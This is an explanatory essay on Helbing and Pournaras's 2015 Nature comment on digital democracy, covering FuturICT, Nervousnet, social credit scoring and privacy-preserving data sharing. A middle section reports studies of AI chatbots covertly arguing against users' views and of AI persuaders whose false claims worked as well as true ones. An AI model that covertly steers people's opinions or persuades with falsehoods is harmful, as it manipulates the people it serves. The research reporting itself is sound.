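# Helbing and Pournaras's 2015 Nature comment "Build digital democracy"

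## What is the article, and where did it come from?

"Build digital democracy" is a comment by Dirk Helbing and Evangelos Pournaras of ETH Zurich, published in *Nature* in November 2015. They warned that governments and companies could use personal data to steer societies from the centre. As an alternative, they proposed a sensor network run by citizens, and they pointed to Nervousnet, a smartphone platform that their team had begun to build. The comment appeared online on 2 November, according to *Helbing pleads for people's Internet*, an article in Delta, the newspaper of Delft University of Technology. It appeared in print on 5 November, on pages 33 and 34 of volume 527, according to *Build digital democracy*, a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE).

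Helbing was a professor of computational social science, a field that studies societies with computer models and large data sets. He had also just taken up a part-time chair in Delft, and Delta reported that he was looking for ten doctoral students there. Pournaras had a background in engineering. According to *Evangelos Pournaras*, a profile on the website of the research project How is AI Changing Science?, he received his doctorate from Delft in 2013 with a thesis on self-managed distributed socio-technical systems (roughly, networks of machines and people that organise themselves) and was a senior scientist in Zurich from 2014 to 2019. He is now a professor at Leeds.

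A *Nature* comment is an opinion piece. *Other submitted material*, a *Nature* guide for authors archived in 2009, described what the journal then called commentaries as "often provocative" expert pieces on science and its political, ethical and social consequences. An editor commissions them, and the journal keeps them separate from its research papers. The guide requires peer review for review articles and analyses, but its entry on commentaries has no such rule. Helbing and Pournaras reported no experiment. Publication in *Nature* means that an editor found their argument worth airing, but whether it is right depends on evidence from elsewhere.

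### The thesis and its vocabulary

The argument starts with information filters, which are programs, such as search engines and news feeds, that decide what information a person sees. Someone who controls the filters and knows enough about each user to tailor them can steer people who believe they are choosing freely. "Many choices that people consider their own are already determined by algorithms," Helbing and Pournaras wrote, in a line that appears in ETH Zurich's press release, *The battle for informational self-determination* (2015). They concluded that citizens should own and run the systems that gather and sort the data, and use them to make decisions together. This is what they meant by digital democracy. In the release, Helbing used the phrase as shorthand for a "participatory market society", his alternative to top-down control, so it covers much more than online voting.

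A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers a choice without forbidding any option. For example, a canteen can nudge its customers by putting fruit at eye level and cake on the bottom shelf. Big nudging uses large amounts of personal data to tailor the nudge to each individual, as if each customer saw a different shelf and could not see anyone else's. In *NERVOUSNET*, a project description and interview posted two months after the comment, Helbing (2016) argued that a state would find even big nudging too weak to make people live healthily or spare the environment, and would then introduce a citizen score, a single number rating a person's conduct, on which loans, jobs or travel could depend. ETH Zurich described such a score as already on its way in China, based partly on web history and the behaviour of a person's social contacts.

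The remaining terms describe the proposal itself. The Internet of Things consists of everyday objects, including phones, that carry sensors and send data over networks. Informational self-determination is a person's right to decide who may use data about them and for what purpose. A data commons is a pool of data that its contributors build, govern and may all use. Under the plan, people would switch on the sensors they already own, choose which data leave the device, and share those data in a pool that anyone could use to build a service. Helbing and Pournaras also had an economic motive: they expected about half of existing jobs to disappear within 10 to 20 years and hoped that open data would give people the material to create new ones.

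### FuturICT and the Planetary Nervous System

Most of the ideas in the comment are older than it. In 2011 Helbing was the scientific coordinator of FuturICT, a plan for a very large European research programme on how society, the economy, technology and the environment affect one another. Steven Bishop, a mathematician at University College London, coordinated the bid. Helbing (2011) observed in *FuturICT* that humanity had built particle accelerators to understand matter but still did not understand the connected systems it lived in. The financial crisis was one of his main examples.

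FuturICT was to have three connected instruments. The Planetary Nervous System would collect data worldwide in real time. The Living Earth Simulator would feed the data into models and run "what if" scenarios. The Global Participatory Platform would open data and models to citizens, businesses and governments. In the ETH Zurich article *Exploring the future with modern information technology*, Rüegg (2011) gave an example of how the simulator could be used. Biofuel production had competed with food crops for land, food prices had risen, and social unrest had followed. A government with a good enough simulation might have foreseen this side effect. The models were meant to handle interactions between up to 10 billion individuals, although Helbing's outline ruled out a digital copy of every person. He thought most questions needed only a coarse, aggregate description.

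The "nervous system" was a network of sensors. Helbing counted as a sensor anything, including the internet, that could supply real-time data on social, economic, environmental or technical systems. Smartphones were an obvious start, since they already contained accelerometers, microphones, compasses and satellite positioning. He also listed what it would take for people to contribute voluntarily: rewards for data, a micropayment system, user control over their own data and its uses, privacy-respecting analysis, and methods that anonymise and aggregate sensitive data on the fly. The list reads much like the later Nervousnet plans, and even the phrase "data commons" appears. Helbing compared the fragmented data of the time to a language in which everybody owns different words.

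*A planetary nervous system for social mining and collective awareness* (2012), a research roadmap by Giannotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, including Helbing, describes more concretely how the system would have worked. It would have used the "digital breadcrumbs" that people leave behind, such as search queries, posts, phone contacts, purchases and location tracks. These raw data carry little meaning, so software would first add some. For instance, it would divide a phone's location track into stops and moves. It would learn from a sample of people who had kept activity diaries which patterns go with working, shopping or fetching children, and then label the trips of new users who had kept no diary. A second stage would look for patterns across all these sources, and a third would give people awareness of their own data and control over it.

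FuturICT sought its funding from the European Commission's flagship programme, which offered each winner up to €1 billion over ten years, about half of it from the EU and the rest from member states and other partners. IMDEA Networks (2012), a research institute in the consortium, reported that FuturICT had ranked first of 21 proposals in the initial round. FuturICT was one of six finalists that received €1.5 million each to develop their plans, and by its own count it had gathered about 2,000 supporters and more than €90 million in offers of matching support. On 28 January 2013 the Commission chose two other projects, one on the material graphene and the Human Brain Project, according to the EU's own account, CORDIS's *Flagships of Science*.

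That account gives no reason for FuturICT's defeat, so the explanations come from the losing team. In Swissinfo's *Big data sociology, a trend for the future?*, published about a year later, Helbing said the project had been a bit ahead of its time, while the winners had a Nobel prize and ten years of research behind them. Bishop blamed himself for not finding a clear enough story to tell. He also said the press had fixed on privacy and possible misuse of the data, a problem the team had meant to address directly. Neither man was neutral, and although Bishop's remark shows that privacy worries had become associated with the project, it does not show that they decided the outcome.

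Helbing told Swissinfo that no funding instrument existed for the large-scale version of the project. Smaller parts of the project continued, though. According to Delta, the European Commission, Delft University of Technology and philanthropists paid for Nervousnet. A modest successor called FuturICT 2.0 ran from February 2017 to the end of 2020.

### From the simulator to the "Citizen Web"

By September 2014, the plan was for citizens to build the Planetary Nervous System. In *Creating ("Making") a Planetary Nervous System as Citizen Web*, Helbing (2014) expected some 150 billion networked sensors within ten years, in coffee machines, fridges, toothbrushes and shoes. He wrote that this could turn into a "dystopian surveillance nightmare" if one company or the state largely controlled it. He proposed that people install the sensors in their own homes, gardens and offices and decide what data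 to release, to whom and for how long. The next year, in *A Planetary Nervous System to Measure and Understand Our Society*, an abstract for a physics conference in Berlin, Helbing (2015) called existing Big Data systems closed, privacy-intrusive and discriminatory, and contrasted them with a platform "by citizens and for citizens".

The comment's closest forerunner is Helbing's essay *SMART DATA* (2015), posted on the FuturICT blog on 25 August and reposted on ODBMS.org in September. It already covers the Chinese rating scheme, the forecast about jobs, the case against steering a complex society from the centre, the "Citizen Web" and Nervousnet. It also describes using the sensor networks behind the Internet of Things, and perhaps those in smartphones, to measure the world around us and build a data commons, and EASE's summary of the comment has nearly the same sentence. The *Nature* piece,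 then, largely condensed a case Helbing had been making publicly for more than a year, now with Pournaras as co-author.

FuturICT, like Nervousnet, had democratic aims. In *FuturICT Flagship Proposal Summary*, Bishop and Helbing (2012) promised a "decentralised, democratically controlled" platform, and in 2011 Helbing had already argued against private monopolies of social data and against managing connected systems from the top down. The ambition to measure the world in real time stayed the same, but the emphasis changed, most clearly on who would be in charge. In the 2012 plan, a consortium of research institutions ran the platform through a strategy board, with advice from a panel of citizens. In the 2015 essay, the users build and manage it. The essay does not mention the Living Earth Simulator, which had been FuturICT's showpiece.

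Warnings of danger also became more prominent. In the 2012 proposal, the possibility of "total surveillance" came up on about page 82, under privacy and data protection. FLAG-ERA's *FuturICT 2.0* (2016), the flyer for the small successor, warns in its abstract of "creeping authoritarianism" through misuse of Big Data and AI.

### Could such a system serve surveillance itself?

The FuturICT team first answered this worry by stating its intentions. Helbing said repeatedly that the team had no interest in tracking individuals, and in IMDEA's *We want to build a Planetary Nervous System* (2013) he said that it wanted to benefit society, not control it. There is no reason to doubt him, but intentions are a weak safeguard. The roadmap by Giannotti and colleagues listed the discovery of "individual social profiles" first among the routes to understanding human behaviour, and an operator with other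 motives could use the same system to infer from a phone's movements when its owner is at work or out shopping. Bishop and Helbing conceded that, without protective technology and procedures, such data collection could enable total surveillance. Their safeguards were consent, deletion of sensitive individual data, encryption and an ethics board, all of which still required people to trust a central institution.

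According to Rüegg, Helbing also wanted an exception in 2011 that would allow limited, democratically controlled inspection of data where necessary to fight corruption and terrorism. The 2014 and 2015 essays do not include this exception, and by January 2016 Helbing was arguing that mass surveillance worked no better against terrorism than ordinary detective work.

The "Citizen Web" is a better answer because it changes where data are stored. If the data stay on millions of phones, and each owner decides what to release, there is no central store for a government to seize or a company to sell. When an interviewer asked whether Nervousnet would make people's lives even more transparent, Helbing said no, citing decentralised storage, anonymised and encrypted data, automatic "forgetting", and each user's choice about what to produce or share. He also imagined a personal data store where users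 could permit or refuse each use of their data. At that point, the store and the forgetting function had yet to be built.

This addresses the fear of a single owner well, but some other fears less well. Anyone can use data in an open pool, including police forces and advertisers, so privacy depends heavily on anonymisation, and the FuturICT proposal had promised to remove identities only as far as was technically possible. Sensors also record people who never agreed to be recorded. A noise meter in an office picks up everyone there, but only the person who installed it has the right to switch it off.

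In the same text, Helbing planned reputation systems that would credit users for contributing data and code, and possibly also for "social, healthy or environmentally friendly behaviour". He wanted many separate ratings, each specific to a context and a community. This is a real difference from the citizen score, which is a single number, but someone would still have to record the behaviour before it could be rewarded.

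Helbing said users would be able to decide who gets which data "given appropriate legal regulations". Without such rules, a bank or an employer could require access to a user's personal data store before offering a loan or a job, and the user would have little power to refuse.

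## Why did the authors think data-driven control from the centre would fail?

Besides worrying about surveillance, Helbing and Pournaras thought that a government that used personal data to steer its citizens would govern badly, however good its intentions. In ETH Zurich's release, Helbing said that a citizen score would weaken civil society and a country's ability to innovate. He gave his reasons in texts he wrote without Pournaras, mainly the *SMART DATA* essay and a later article that overlaps with it, *From remote-controlled to self-controlled citizens* (2017).

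### The "wise king"

The argument starts with there being more data than anyone can read, so people come to depend on filters and on whoever builds them. Helbing wrote that some 3,000 to 5,000 items of data already existed on each person, and that people are surprisingly predictable because their habits are regular. He thought that recommender systems, customised advertisements and personalised search results were already steering behaviour. He added in a footnote that some experts believed nudging could change up to 20 per cent of votes.

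A government could use the same tools for good ends. In *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*, published in Scientific American, Helbing and his co-authors imagined such a ruler as a "wise king" with enough data to bring about the social results he wants without involving citizens in the decision.

Helbing's main objection is that the king would have to choose what to maximise, such as income per head, sustainability, life span, peace or happiness, and no scientific method can settle that choice. If longer working hours raised incomes but shortened lives, data might show the size of both effects, but not how many euros a year of life is worth. Helbing also cites Immanuel Kant, who held that a government that decides how its citizens should be happy is a despot.

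This is a good argument against a ruler who claims to have derived the goal from data, but a weaker one against central control in general. Parliaments also have no scientific method for weighing growth against the environment, and they decide by voting. An elected government could take its goals from the voters and then use data to pursue them. In *SMART DATA*, Helbing replied that a complex society needs many goals at once, because people lead different lives and because variety makes it more likely that someone has a solution when something unexpected happens. That seems right for businesses and ways of life, but it helps less with a decision that binds everybody, such as the level of a carbon tax.

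### What a centre cannot know

Helbing thought that even with an agreed goal, the centre would lack the means to reach it. He assumed that processing power doubles every 18 months and the volume of data every 12. Over three years, processing power would grow fourfold and data eightfold, halving the share of data that anyone can process. This decline is less serious than it sounds. Helbing himself pointed out that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps only 0.1 per cent of its measurements, because physicists can use theory to identify the ones they need.

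The argument about bandwidth is stronger. Networks can carry only part of the data to a central office, and a good decision may need the local detail that gets left out. For example, a ministry that sees only a district's average electricity use cannot tell a family that saves energy from one that cannot pay the bill.

Large data sets also contain patterns that arose by chance, and a model fitted too closely to past data will treat them as real. Helbing's example was Google Flu Trends, which tried to track influenza through web searches. He considered it less powerful than a model that uses little data but represents how diseases spread. But citizens who analyse shared data can make the same mistake.

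Helbing expected criminals, terrorists or extremists to break into any powerful central system eventually. The "Citizen Web" would have no central store to attack, although a flaw in an app that all the phones run would expose every phone. He also feared that constant steering would displace the customs by which families, companies and associations organise themselves. This remains a conjecture, and he cited no study to support it.

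### The traffic lights

Helbing relied on his own work on traffic for the claim that local control can beat central control. The computing time needed to find the best schedule for all the lights in a city explodes as the network grows. Engineers therefore tend to prepare schedules in advance for typical situations, such as the morning rush hour. In *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, Lämmer and Helbing (2008) objected that the typical situation never quite occurs, and proposed that each junction respond to the cars actually approaching it.

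In their scheme, a controller at the junction computes a priority for every incoming road and gives green to the highest:

priority = n / (p + s + g)

Here n is the number of cars the road would clear, g is the green time they need, s is the time still needed to switch safely to that road, and p is a penalty for interrupting the road that now has green. Suppose a one-lane side street has green and four cars left, which need eight seconds. Its priority is 4/8, or 0.5. Twenty cars are approaching on a two-lane main road. They need 20 seconds of green, switching takes five, and the penalty adds at most another five, so the main road's priority is at least 20/30, or 0.67. The main road therefore gets green, and the four cars wait.

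In simulations of a single junction, this rule worked well in light traffic. Above about 60 per cent utilisation it failed, because the side streets got too little green and their queues kept growing. Lämmer and Helbing therefore added a second rule. A road whose queue passes a critical length goes on a list, and the controller serves the list before anything else. The critical length shrinks as the wait grows, so every road gets its turn within a fixed maximum time, three minutes in this test. Used alone, the second rule did worse than an ordinary fixed cycle. The two rules together gave shorter queues than the fixed cycle at every level of demand. They also did better than the fixed cycle in a simulated grid of 81 junctions, until the first junctions had more traffic than they could handle.

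Helbing later drew the broader conclusion that self-organised lights can perform better than lights run by a traffic control centre. The 2008 simulations do not establish that. In the grid, the self-organised lights were tested against lights on a fixed 90-second cycle, with random time shifts between junctions, so neighbouring lights were not coordinated. A control centre with live data would have been much harder to beat.

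Helbing's own argument creates a further problem for the analogy with society. Lämmer and Helbing could compare their lights with the fixed cycle because they had a measure of success, the total time that drivers spend waiting. The "wise king" argument depends on society having no such measure. But without a measure of what society should maximise, nobody can say that self-organisation does better than central control. Even for traffic lights, where the measure was clear, local decisions worked only under a rule that the designers had imposed on every junction to protect the side streets. This is a decent argument for local freedom within common laws, but that is a more modest idea than doing without a centre.

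### The wisdom of crowds

Helbing also thought that steering people would make them too similar, and that a society of similar people makes worse decisions. For example, four people might guess 60, 90, 110 and 140 for a quantity whose true value is 100. Their errors cancel out, so the average guess is exactly 100. If a filter pulls each guess halfway towards 130, the guesses become 95, 110, 120 and 135, and their average rises to 115. The group's estimate is now worse, even though the average individual error has fallen from 25 to 17.5.

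The damage in this example comes from the filter pulling guesses towards the wrong number. If it had pulled everyone halfway towards 100, the guesses would have become just as similar, but the average would have stayed correct. So it matters whether a loss of variety does harm by itself.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and two colleagues, one of them Helbing, studied this with 144 students at ETH Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. They gave five estimates for each question and earned money for those within 40 per cent of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between rounds, they learned nothing about the others' answers for two of the questions, saw the group's average for another two, and saw everybody's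 estimates for the remaining two.

The simple average of the students' guesses was inaccurate even before they saw each other's estimates. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006, but the first guesses averaged 838 because a few people guessed far too high. The researchers judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large guesses and came to 174. When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the group's error did not change significantly, and it fell slightly in the groups that saw the average. However, the true value, which had been near the middle of the guesses, was now closer to the edge of their range. The students also became more confident, although the group as a whole was no more accurate.

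Helbing cited this experiment to support the claim that influencing people's decisions leads to "bad decision outcomes", but that claim goes beyond the result. The groups lost the disagreement that would have warned an observer that the answer was uncertain, but they did not become worse at estimating. Losing that warning does matter for a government that relies on expert advice. The experiment also did not test deliberate steering, because the students saw only honest guesses and had no reason to conform.

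The finding also raises a doubt about Helbing and Pournaras's own plans. Lorenz and colleagues suspected that open democratic debate, with its opinion polls and mass media, makes people's estimates converge in the same way. If they were right, a public pool of live data on what everyone else is doing could reduce variety too.

Helbing blamed personalised information for an apparently opposite problem, the "filter bubble", in which people rarely meet opposing views and groups grow apart. Both could happen at once if people became more alike within each group while the groups diverged. But his evidence was weak. For the bubble he cited Eli Pariser's 2011 book of that name, and for polarisation a study of the US House of Representatives. Growing partisanship in Congress does not show that news feeds divided the public, or how strong a bubble is. To measure a bubble's strength, researchers would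 have to change what some people see and compare them with others whose information they left alone.

### How far can anyone steer opinion?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did something similar with AI chatbots in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

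Helbing and Pournaras feared this kind of influence, from a tool that people use every day and that influences them without their knowledge. In this experiment it had little effect. A filter in a news feed or search engine could be more powerful, because it can put a subject in front of people, whereas the chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise. A shift of one point could also decide a close referendum, but it is much smaller than a shift of 20 per cent of votes.

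Open persuasion by AI is much stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In the debating studies, AI moved people's agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Coaching the debaters against the AI did not close the gap. AI also had more than three times the effect of professional canvassers on donations to Save the Children. But in the policy studies, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers went back to participants five to ten months later.

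Helbing expected the power to steer people to come from knowing a lot about each of them. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage over coached debaters to the amount of information it could fit into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they slowed it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. So a persuader may need less personal data than Helbing supposed. The researchers shared his concern about who would hold the power, because companies that build the models could tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

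Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that there was no evidence of such strong effects outside experiments, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. Neither experiment tested nudging in the strict sense, such as changing which option a form selects by default. But the argument starts from filters that steer people unnoticed, and the best direct test found a very small effect. This is the most serious factual problem with the case. The danger looks greatest when people know that someone is arguing with them.

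### Chile, Singapore and China

Helbing named several countries that had tried to run society with data. The first was Chile, whose experiment in the early 1970s, he wrote, "ended in tragedy". But he explained in a footnote that a military coup ended it, so the case doesn't show whether the system would have worked.

Singapore was a harder case for Helbing, because many people regarded it as a success. He replied that it had been a tax haven, that it profited from innovations made in Western democracies, and that its ruling party had been losing votes. Borrowing a comparison from the physicist Geoffrey West, he added that Singapore is run like a company, and that 40 to 50 per cent of the top 500 companies disappear within ten years, while cities last for centuries. The point about imported innovations is fair, since it suggests that not every country could copy Singapore. The comparison with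 companies is weak, because a state can collect data and plan centrally like a company without facing takeover or bankruptcy.

The Chinese internet company Baidu had invited the military to join its China Brain project, which was to predict people's behaviour from their web searches. This is evidence of ambition, but not of whether such control works.

The citizen score was the most striking example, but the authors got an important part of it wrong. China has no single national score of this kind, according to *China's social credit score*, an article from MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China. The social credit system is fragmented, makes little use of digital technology and deals mainly with businesses. The news service Table.Media reported in *Social Credit System* (2025) that there was still no comprehensive score for citizens in April 2025, though citizens were no better protected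 from state control.

The Chinese government has not given up on a unified system. In March 2025, the State Council and the Communist Party's Central Committee issued a guideline that calls for common rules covering "all types of entities". But the plan for a comprehensive evaluation that followed in April 2026 concerns companies, according to the law firm CMS.

Some local authorities did build what the authors described. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises a study of one such place, which the researchers call Meritown. Every adult there had a score that started at 1,000 points and was tied to their national identity number. The warning about what officials might do with a score was therefore plausible. The authors were wrong to present scoring as a national scheme, which weakens their claim that the danger had already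 arrived on that scale but doesn't affect their argument about what a score would do to people.

Helbing had predicted that a centre would struggle to make use of everyone's local data, and the reasons why no national social credit score emerged in China offer him some support. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* describes many agencies with their own interests, no common standards for collecting and processing data, and strong criticism from Chinese lawyers. The centre did struggle, but because of bureaucratic and legal obstacles rather than the technical ones he had expected.

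### Three forecasts

In 2015 Helbing repeated his forecast of 150 billion connected things within ten years. The market research firm IoT Analytics (2025) put the number at 21.1 billion for the end of 2025 and did not expect it to pass 50 billion until about 2035. The firm uses a different definition, which leaves out phones and computers and counts only the gateway where many sensors share one. Another 10 billion devices would still bring the total to only about a fifth of the forecast. The error barely weakens the argument, because 20 billion devices are plenty for surveillance and for measuring the world.

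He also wrote that the volume of data would then double every 12 hours. That rate could not last long, because 60 doublings in a month would multiply the world's data by about a billion billion. The case against central control depends only on the much weaker claim that data grow faster than anyone's ability to process and transmit them, so this mistake doesn't undermine it either.

Of the three forecasts, only the one that half of all jobs would disappear within 10 to 20 years appears in ETH Zurich's release. In his own texts, Helbing based it on a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who had estimated how susceptible jobs were to computerisation. The forecast claimed more than that paper did, because a job that a computer could do may still go to a person for reasons of cost, law or preference. Half of all jobs had not disappeared by 2025, but the longer deadline is 2035,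 and AI has improved so quickly that it is too early to call the forecast wrong. If it proves wrong, the authors lose much of their economic reason for urgency, but a central planner would still lack local knowledge and a scientific way to choose society's goals.

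## What did they propose to build, and how much of it worked?

The plan centred on Nervousnet, through which people would measure their surroundings with their phones and pool the results. ETH Zurich described three ways to take part (contributing data, analysing the pooled data and sharing code) and said that about a dozen research groups in Europe, Japan and the United States were helping to develop it. Helbing also wanted to add safeguards against particular dangers, and in his January 2016 project description he noted how far each had progressed.

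| Measure | Danger it was meant to answer | State in January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that users switch on or off one by one | Collection without consent | Working |
| Random identifiers that change over time | Tracing data back to a person | Working |
| Distributed storage and control | Attack on, or manipulation of, a central store | Working, with more to come |
| Filters and analyses that users choose | Control over what people see | Not yet user-friendly |
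| Open code and interfaces | Hidden functions and closed markets | Adopted as policy, but interface not yet user-friendly |
| Automatic deletion | Old data piling up | To be done |
| Personal data store | Uses that the person never agreed to | To be done |
| Micro-payments and other incentives | Too few people taking part | To be done |
| Reputation systems and community moderators | Misuse of an open system | To be done |
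| Online deliberation platform | Decisions that ignore what citizens know | To be done |

Nervousnet could collect sensor data, disguise its users and let them control what they shared, but the deliberation platform, the part closest to democratic decision-making, did not exist. It was meant to combine many people's knowledge and ideas into better solutions. Without it, residents could use Nervousnet to show how loud their main street was, but not to decide together whether to close the street to lorries.

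Each permission in the personal data store could have a time limit. A software assistant on the phone would learn the owner's preferences and help with requests, such as those from a bank. Companies could tailor an offer to a customer's data without learning who the customer was.

Most of Nervousnet's code was open so that experts could check its security, but developers of commercial apps that ran on it could keep their code secret. A user who trusted the platform would still have had to trust each app that received its readings.

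### From the phone to the map

The most finished example was SwarmPulse, a related service for mapping sensor readings. Suppose a woman wants to record the noise beside a busy road. Nervousnet passes her phone's microphone signal through a digital filter and gives apps only the noise level, so they have no access to what she says. She can keep the reading on her phone or share it.

Pulikal's *SwarmPulse mapping the world together* describes an app that shows users the current reading and lets them choose when to upload it to a server. The reading then appears on a live map that anyone can open in a browser. In "Time-Machine" mode, visitors can pick a past date and time and see half an hour of data from then.

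A noise map needs locations, and location is the most revealing data a phone records. Nervousnet therefore either blocked GPS or left it off by default. Once a user shares her location, her privacy depends on how often her random identifier changes. If it stays the same for a week, her readings from home, work and the gym can be linked to each other. Pournaras and his co-authors later cited research showing that four records of time and place can identify 95 per cent of people. A new identifier for every reading would prevent the linking, but a reading taken in her garden at midnight would still point to her house.

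Distributed storage was also limited, because only the data people kept to themselves stayed on their phones. Shared data went to servers. Nervousnet was meant to have many servers, and groups of users could run their own.

The sensors could also reveal social connections between users. The team deployed an early prototype at the 2014 Chaos Communication Congress, a gathering of hackers in Hamburg. The session announcement, the Chaos Computer Club's *Sensing proximity* (2014), promised indoor navigation and a "social graph" of the app's users, which is a map of those connections. The users were volunteers, but a government would need the same kind of map to score people on the behaviour of their social contacts, which ETH Zurich described as part of the Chinese citizen score.

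The status list marks SwarmPulse as "to be done", although ETH Zurich had described it as working two months earlier. Perhaps it had not yet become part of Nervousnet.

In an article published in January 2017, Helbing wrote that the Nervousnet app was available in Apple's and Google's app stores and let users control about ten sensors. The team was still working on encryption and still planned to add the personal data store. Prasad Pulikal, who designed the platform's architecture, kept his own copy of the Android code on a Nervousnet page on GitHub and archived it on 30 October 2019, making it read-only. This suggests that maintenance had ended by late 2019, but his was not the project's main copy, so work may have continued elsewhere. The main code is still public on the project's own Nervousnet page.

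### Coarse data and accurate totals

Pournaras spent much of the following years studying whether anyone can still learn something useful from the data people share when they may hold back as much as they like, a problem any data commons has to solve.

Pournaras, Nikolic and colleagues (2016), in *Self-regulatory information sharing in participatory social sensing*, proposed that each person should decide how coarse their data are. Software that acts for the person sorts the readings from a day or a week into groups of similar values, and replaces each reading with the central value of its group. The researchers measured the result, which they called summarisation, like this:

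summarisation = 1 − k / T

Here T is the number of readings in the period and k is the number of different values that remain. A smart meter that records electricity use every half hour takes 48 readings a day. If the software reduces them to four values, the summarisation is 1 − 4/48, or about 0.92. With one value for the whole day, it is about 0.98.

In the first case, the electricity company still receives 48 entries, each with one of the four values. It can no longer see small differences in use, but it may well see when the household gets up. The researchers also pointed out that coarsening each day separately hides detail within a day but not differences between days, so a week of such data could still show that a family went away for the weekend.

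Coarse data can still give accurate totals. Suppose one household uses 1.2 units of electricity in half an hour and another uses 0.8, and the software reports both as 1.0. The first figure is wrong by 17 per cent and the second by 25 per cent, but the total is 2.0 either way. When Pournaras and colleagues tested the system on data from an Irish smart-meter trial and from the Hamburg congress, they found that large errors in individual data had little effect on the accuracy of the overall result, because "local errors cancel out".

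This works only if some errors are too high and others too low. If the two households used 1.2 and 1.3 and the software reported 1.0 for both, the total would be 2.0 instead of 2.5. This could happen on an unusually cold evening, when everybody uses more than their typical amount and the electricity company most needs the right figure.

Asikis and Pournaras (2017), in *Optimization of Privacy-Utility Trade-offs under Informational Self-determination*, studied methods that add random noise to each reading. The noise is as likely to raise a figure as to lower it, so more of it cancels out as more people contribute. If 100 similar households each report a figure that is typically 20 per cent off, and their errors are independent, the total is typically only 2 per cent off. They also gave a formal proof of how totals can stay accurate when users choose different privacy settings, which matters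 for any system that promises informational self-determination. They warned that attackers can remove some kinds of noise, and that the type of grouping used in the 2016 system can also be vulnerable.

This works much better for a city than for a street corner, because the errors of three people measuring noise at one junction are less likely to cancel out. Helbing's case against central control relied on local detail that averages leave out, and coarsening removes some of that detail from the shared data. Each person keeps their own exact readings, but neighbours deciding something together have only the coarse ones.

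### What happens when people are paid

The 2016 system also had a market for data. A data collector sets a fixed budget, divides it among the levels of detail, and splits each part equally among the people who chose that level. Suppose the budget is €100 for 100 people, with €60 reserved for detailed data. If ten people provide detailed data, they get €6 each, and the other 90 get about 44 cents each from the remaining €40. If too few people offer detail and the totals become inaccurate, the collector can move more of the budget to detailed data.

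The researchers in that study used people's answers to survey questions about saving electricity to estimate how much data they would share. Nobody sold any data, and rewards were not tested on the Nervousnet data. The study therefore shows that such a market can be calculated, but not how people would behave in it.

In *Collective privacy recovery* (2024), Pournaras, Ballandies and colleagues did pay people. According to the preprint, *Collective Privacy Recovery* (2023), they recruited 123 people in Zurich, mostly students and all with Android phones, and 89 took part in every phase. Participants answered 64 questions, each about how much data from one phone sensor they would share, with whom and for what purpose. One question might concern noise data used by a corporation for health. They could share all the data, none, or 25, 50 or 75 per cent. The choices were real because the participants'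 phones collected the data and the organisations could access what participants had agreed to share.

The participants first made these choices without a reward. Then, on two separate days, they earned more if they shared more, up to 15 Swiss francs a day. The app showed them their privacy level and earnings, and they could revise their answers as often as they liked. The researchers recorded 27,403 decisions altogether.

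Privacy was 44 per cent lower on the first paid day than under the unpaid choices, and 45.9 per cent lower on the second. Some participants shared little even when paid, and others shared a lot without payment. Another group went from sharing little to sharing a great deal once paid. The researchers found no group that gave up a moderate amount of privacy.

This is a problem for the micro-payments in Helbing's plan, which were supposed to attract people to a system that protects privacy. In this experiment, a small amount of money persuaded people to give up nearly half of their privacy. The trade was voluntary, and 15 francs may have been worth more to them than a day of accelerometer readings, but payment also changed what they paid attention to. Without it, their choices depended most on who would receive the data and for what purpose, whereas the type of data mattered most when they were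 trying to earn more. Informational self-determination is about recipients and purposes, so a payment that makes people care less about both weakens it, even if they accept the payment voluntarily.

The design of the rewards makes this worse. The researchers offered each participant more for the kinds of data they had earlier called intrusive, without explicitly telling them. This was a hidden, personalised incentive to do something that people had said they were wary of. It isn't quite big nudging, because it changed what people earned and not only how the options looked, and it used a few survey answers instead of masses of data. A commercial buyer of data could do the same with far better information. A fixed payment for taking part would avoid the problem, because nobody would earn more by revealing more, but it would give up the market that was supposed to supply detailed data when a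 service needed them.

Pournaras and colleagues proposed a different remedy: letting software coordinate what people share. If a traffic service needs only half of the available location data, people don't all need to share everything. Each participant has a software agent that chooses among three plans: the person's unpaid choices and their choices on each of the two paid days. The agents exchange running totals, not individual choices, and adjust their selections until the combined data come close to a target. Average privacy recovered by 77 per cent from its paid level, to slightly below the unpaid level. The pooled data also matched the target better than either the paid or the unpaid choices had, and cost 10.7 per cent less than the paid data.

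But the researchers calculated all this afterwards, from choices that people had already made. No participant received a recommendation from an agent, and the researchers acknowledged that they would need another study to find out whether people accept such advice. They also based the targets on the participants' own unpaid choices rather than on the needs of a real service. Their calculation of how much unnecessary sharing a group could avoid is promising, but so far they have observed only the loss of privacy that came with payment, not the recovery.

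### Would the ratings have become a citizen score?

Helbing's plan to reward "healthy" or "social" behaviour looks uncomfortably like a citizen score. In 2017 he added that reputation, qualifications and community rules would determine which sensors and functions people could use and how much data they could have.

His plan for many separate ratings would have limited the damage from a poor one. Someone whose cycling club rated her route reports poorly would not lose her standing in a neighbourhood group or her chance of a loan. Communities could also disagree about what deserves credit, whereas a state that issues a single score has to impose one standard on everybody.

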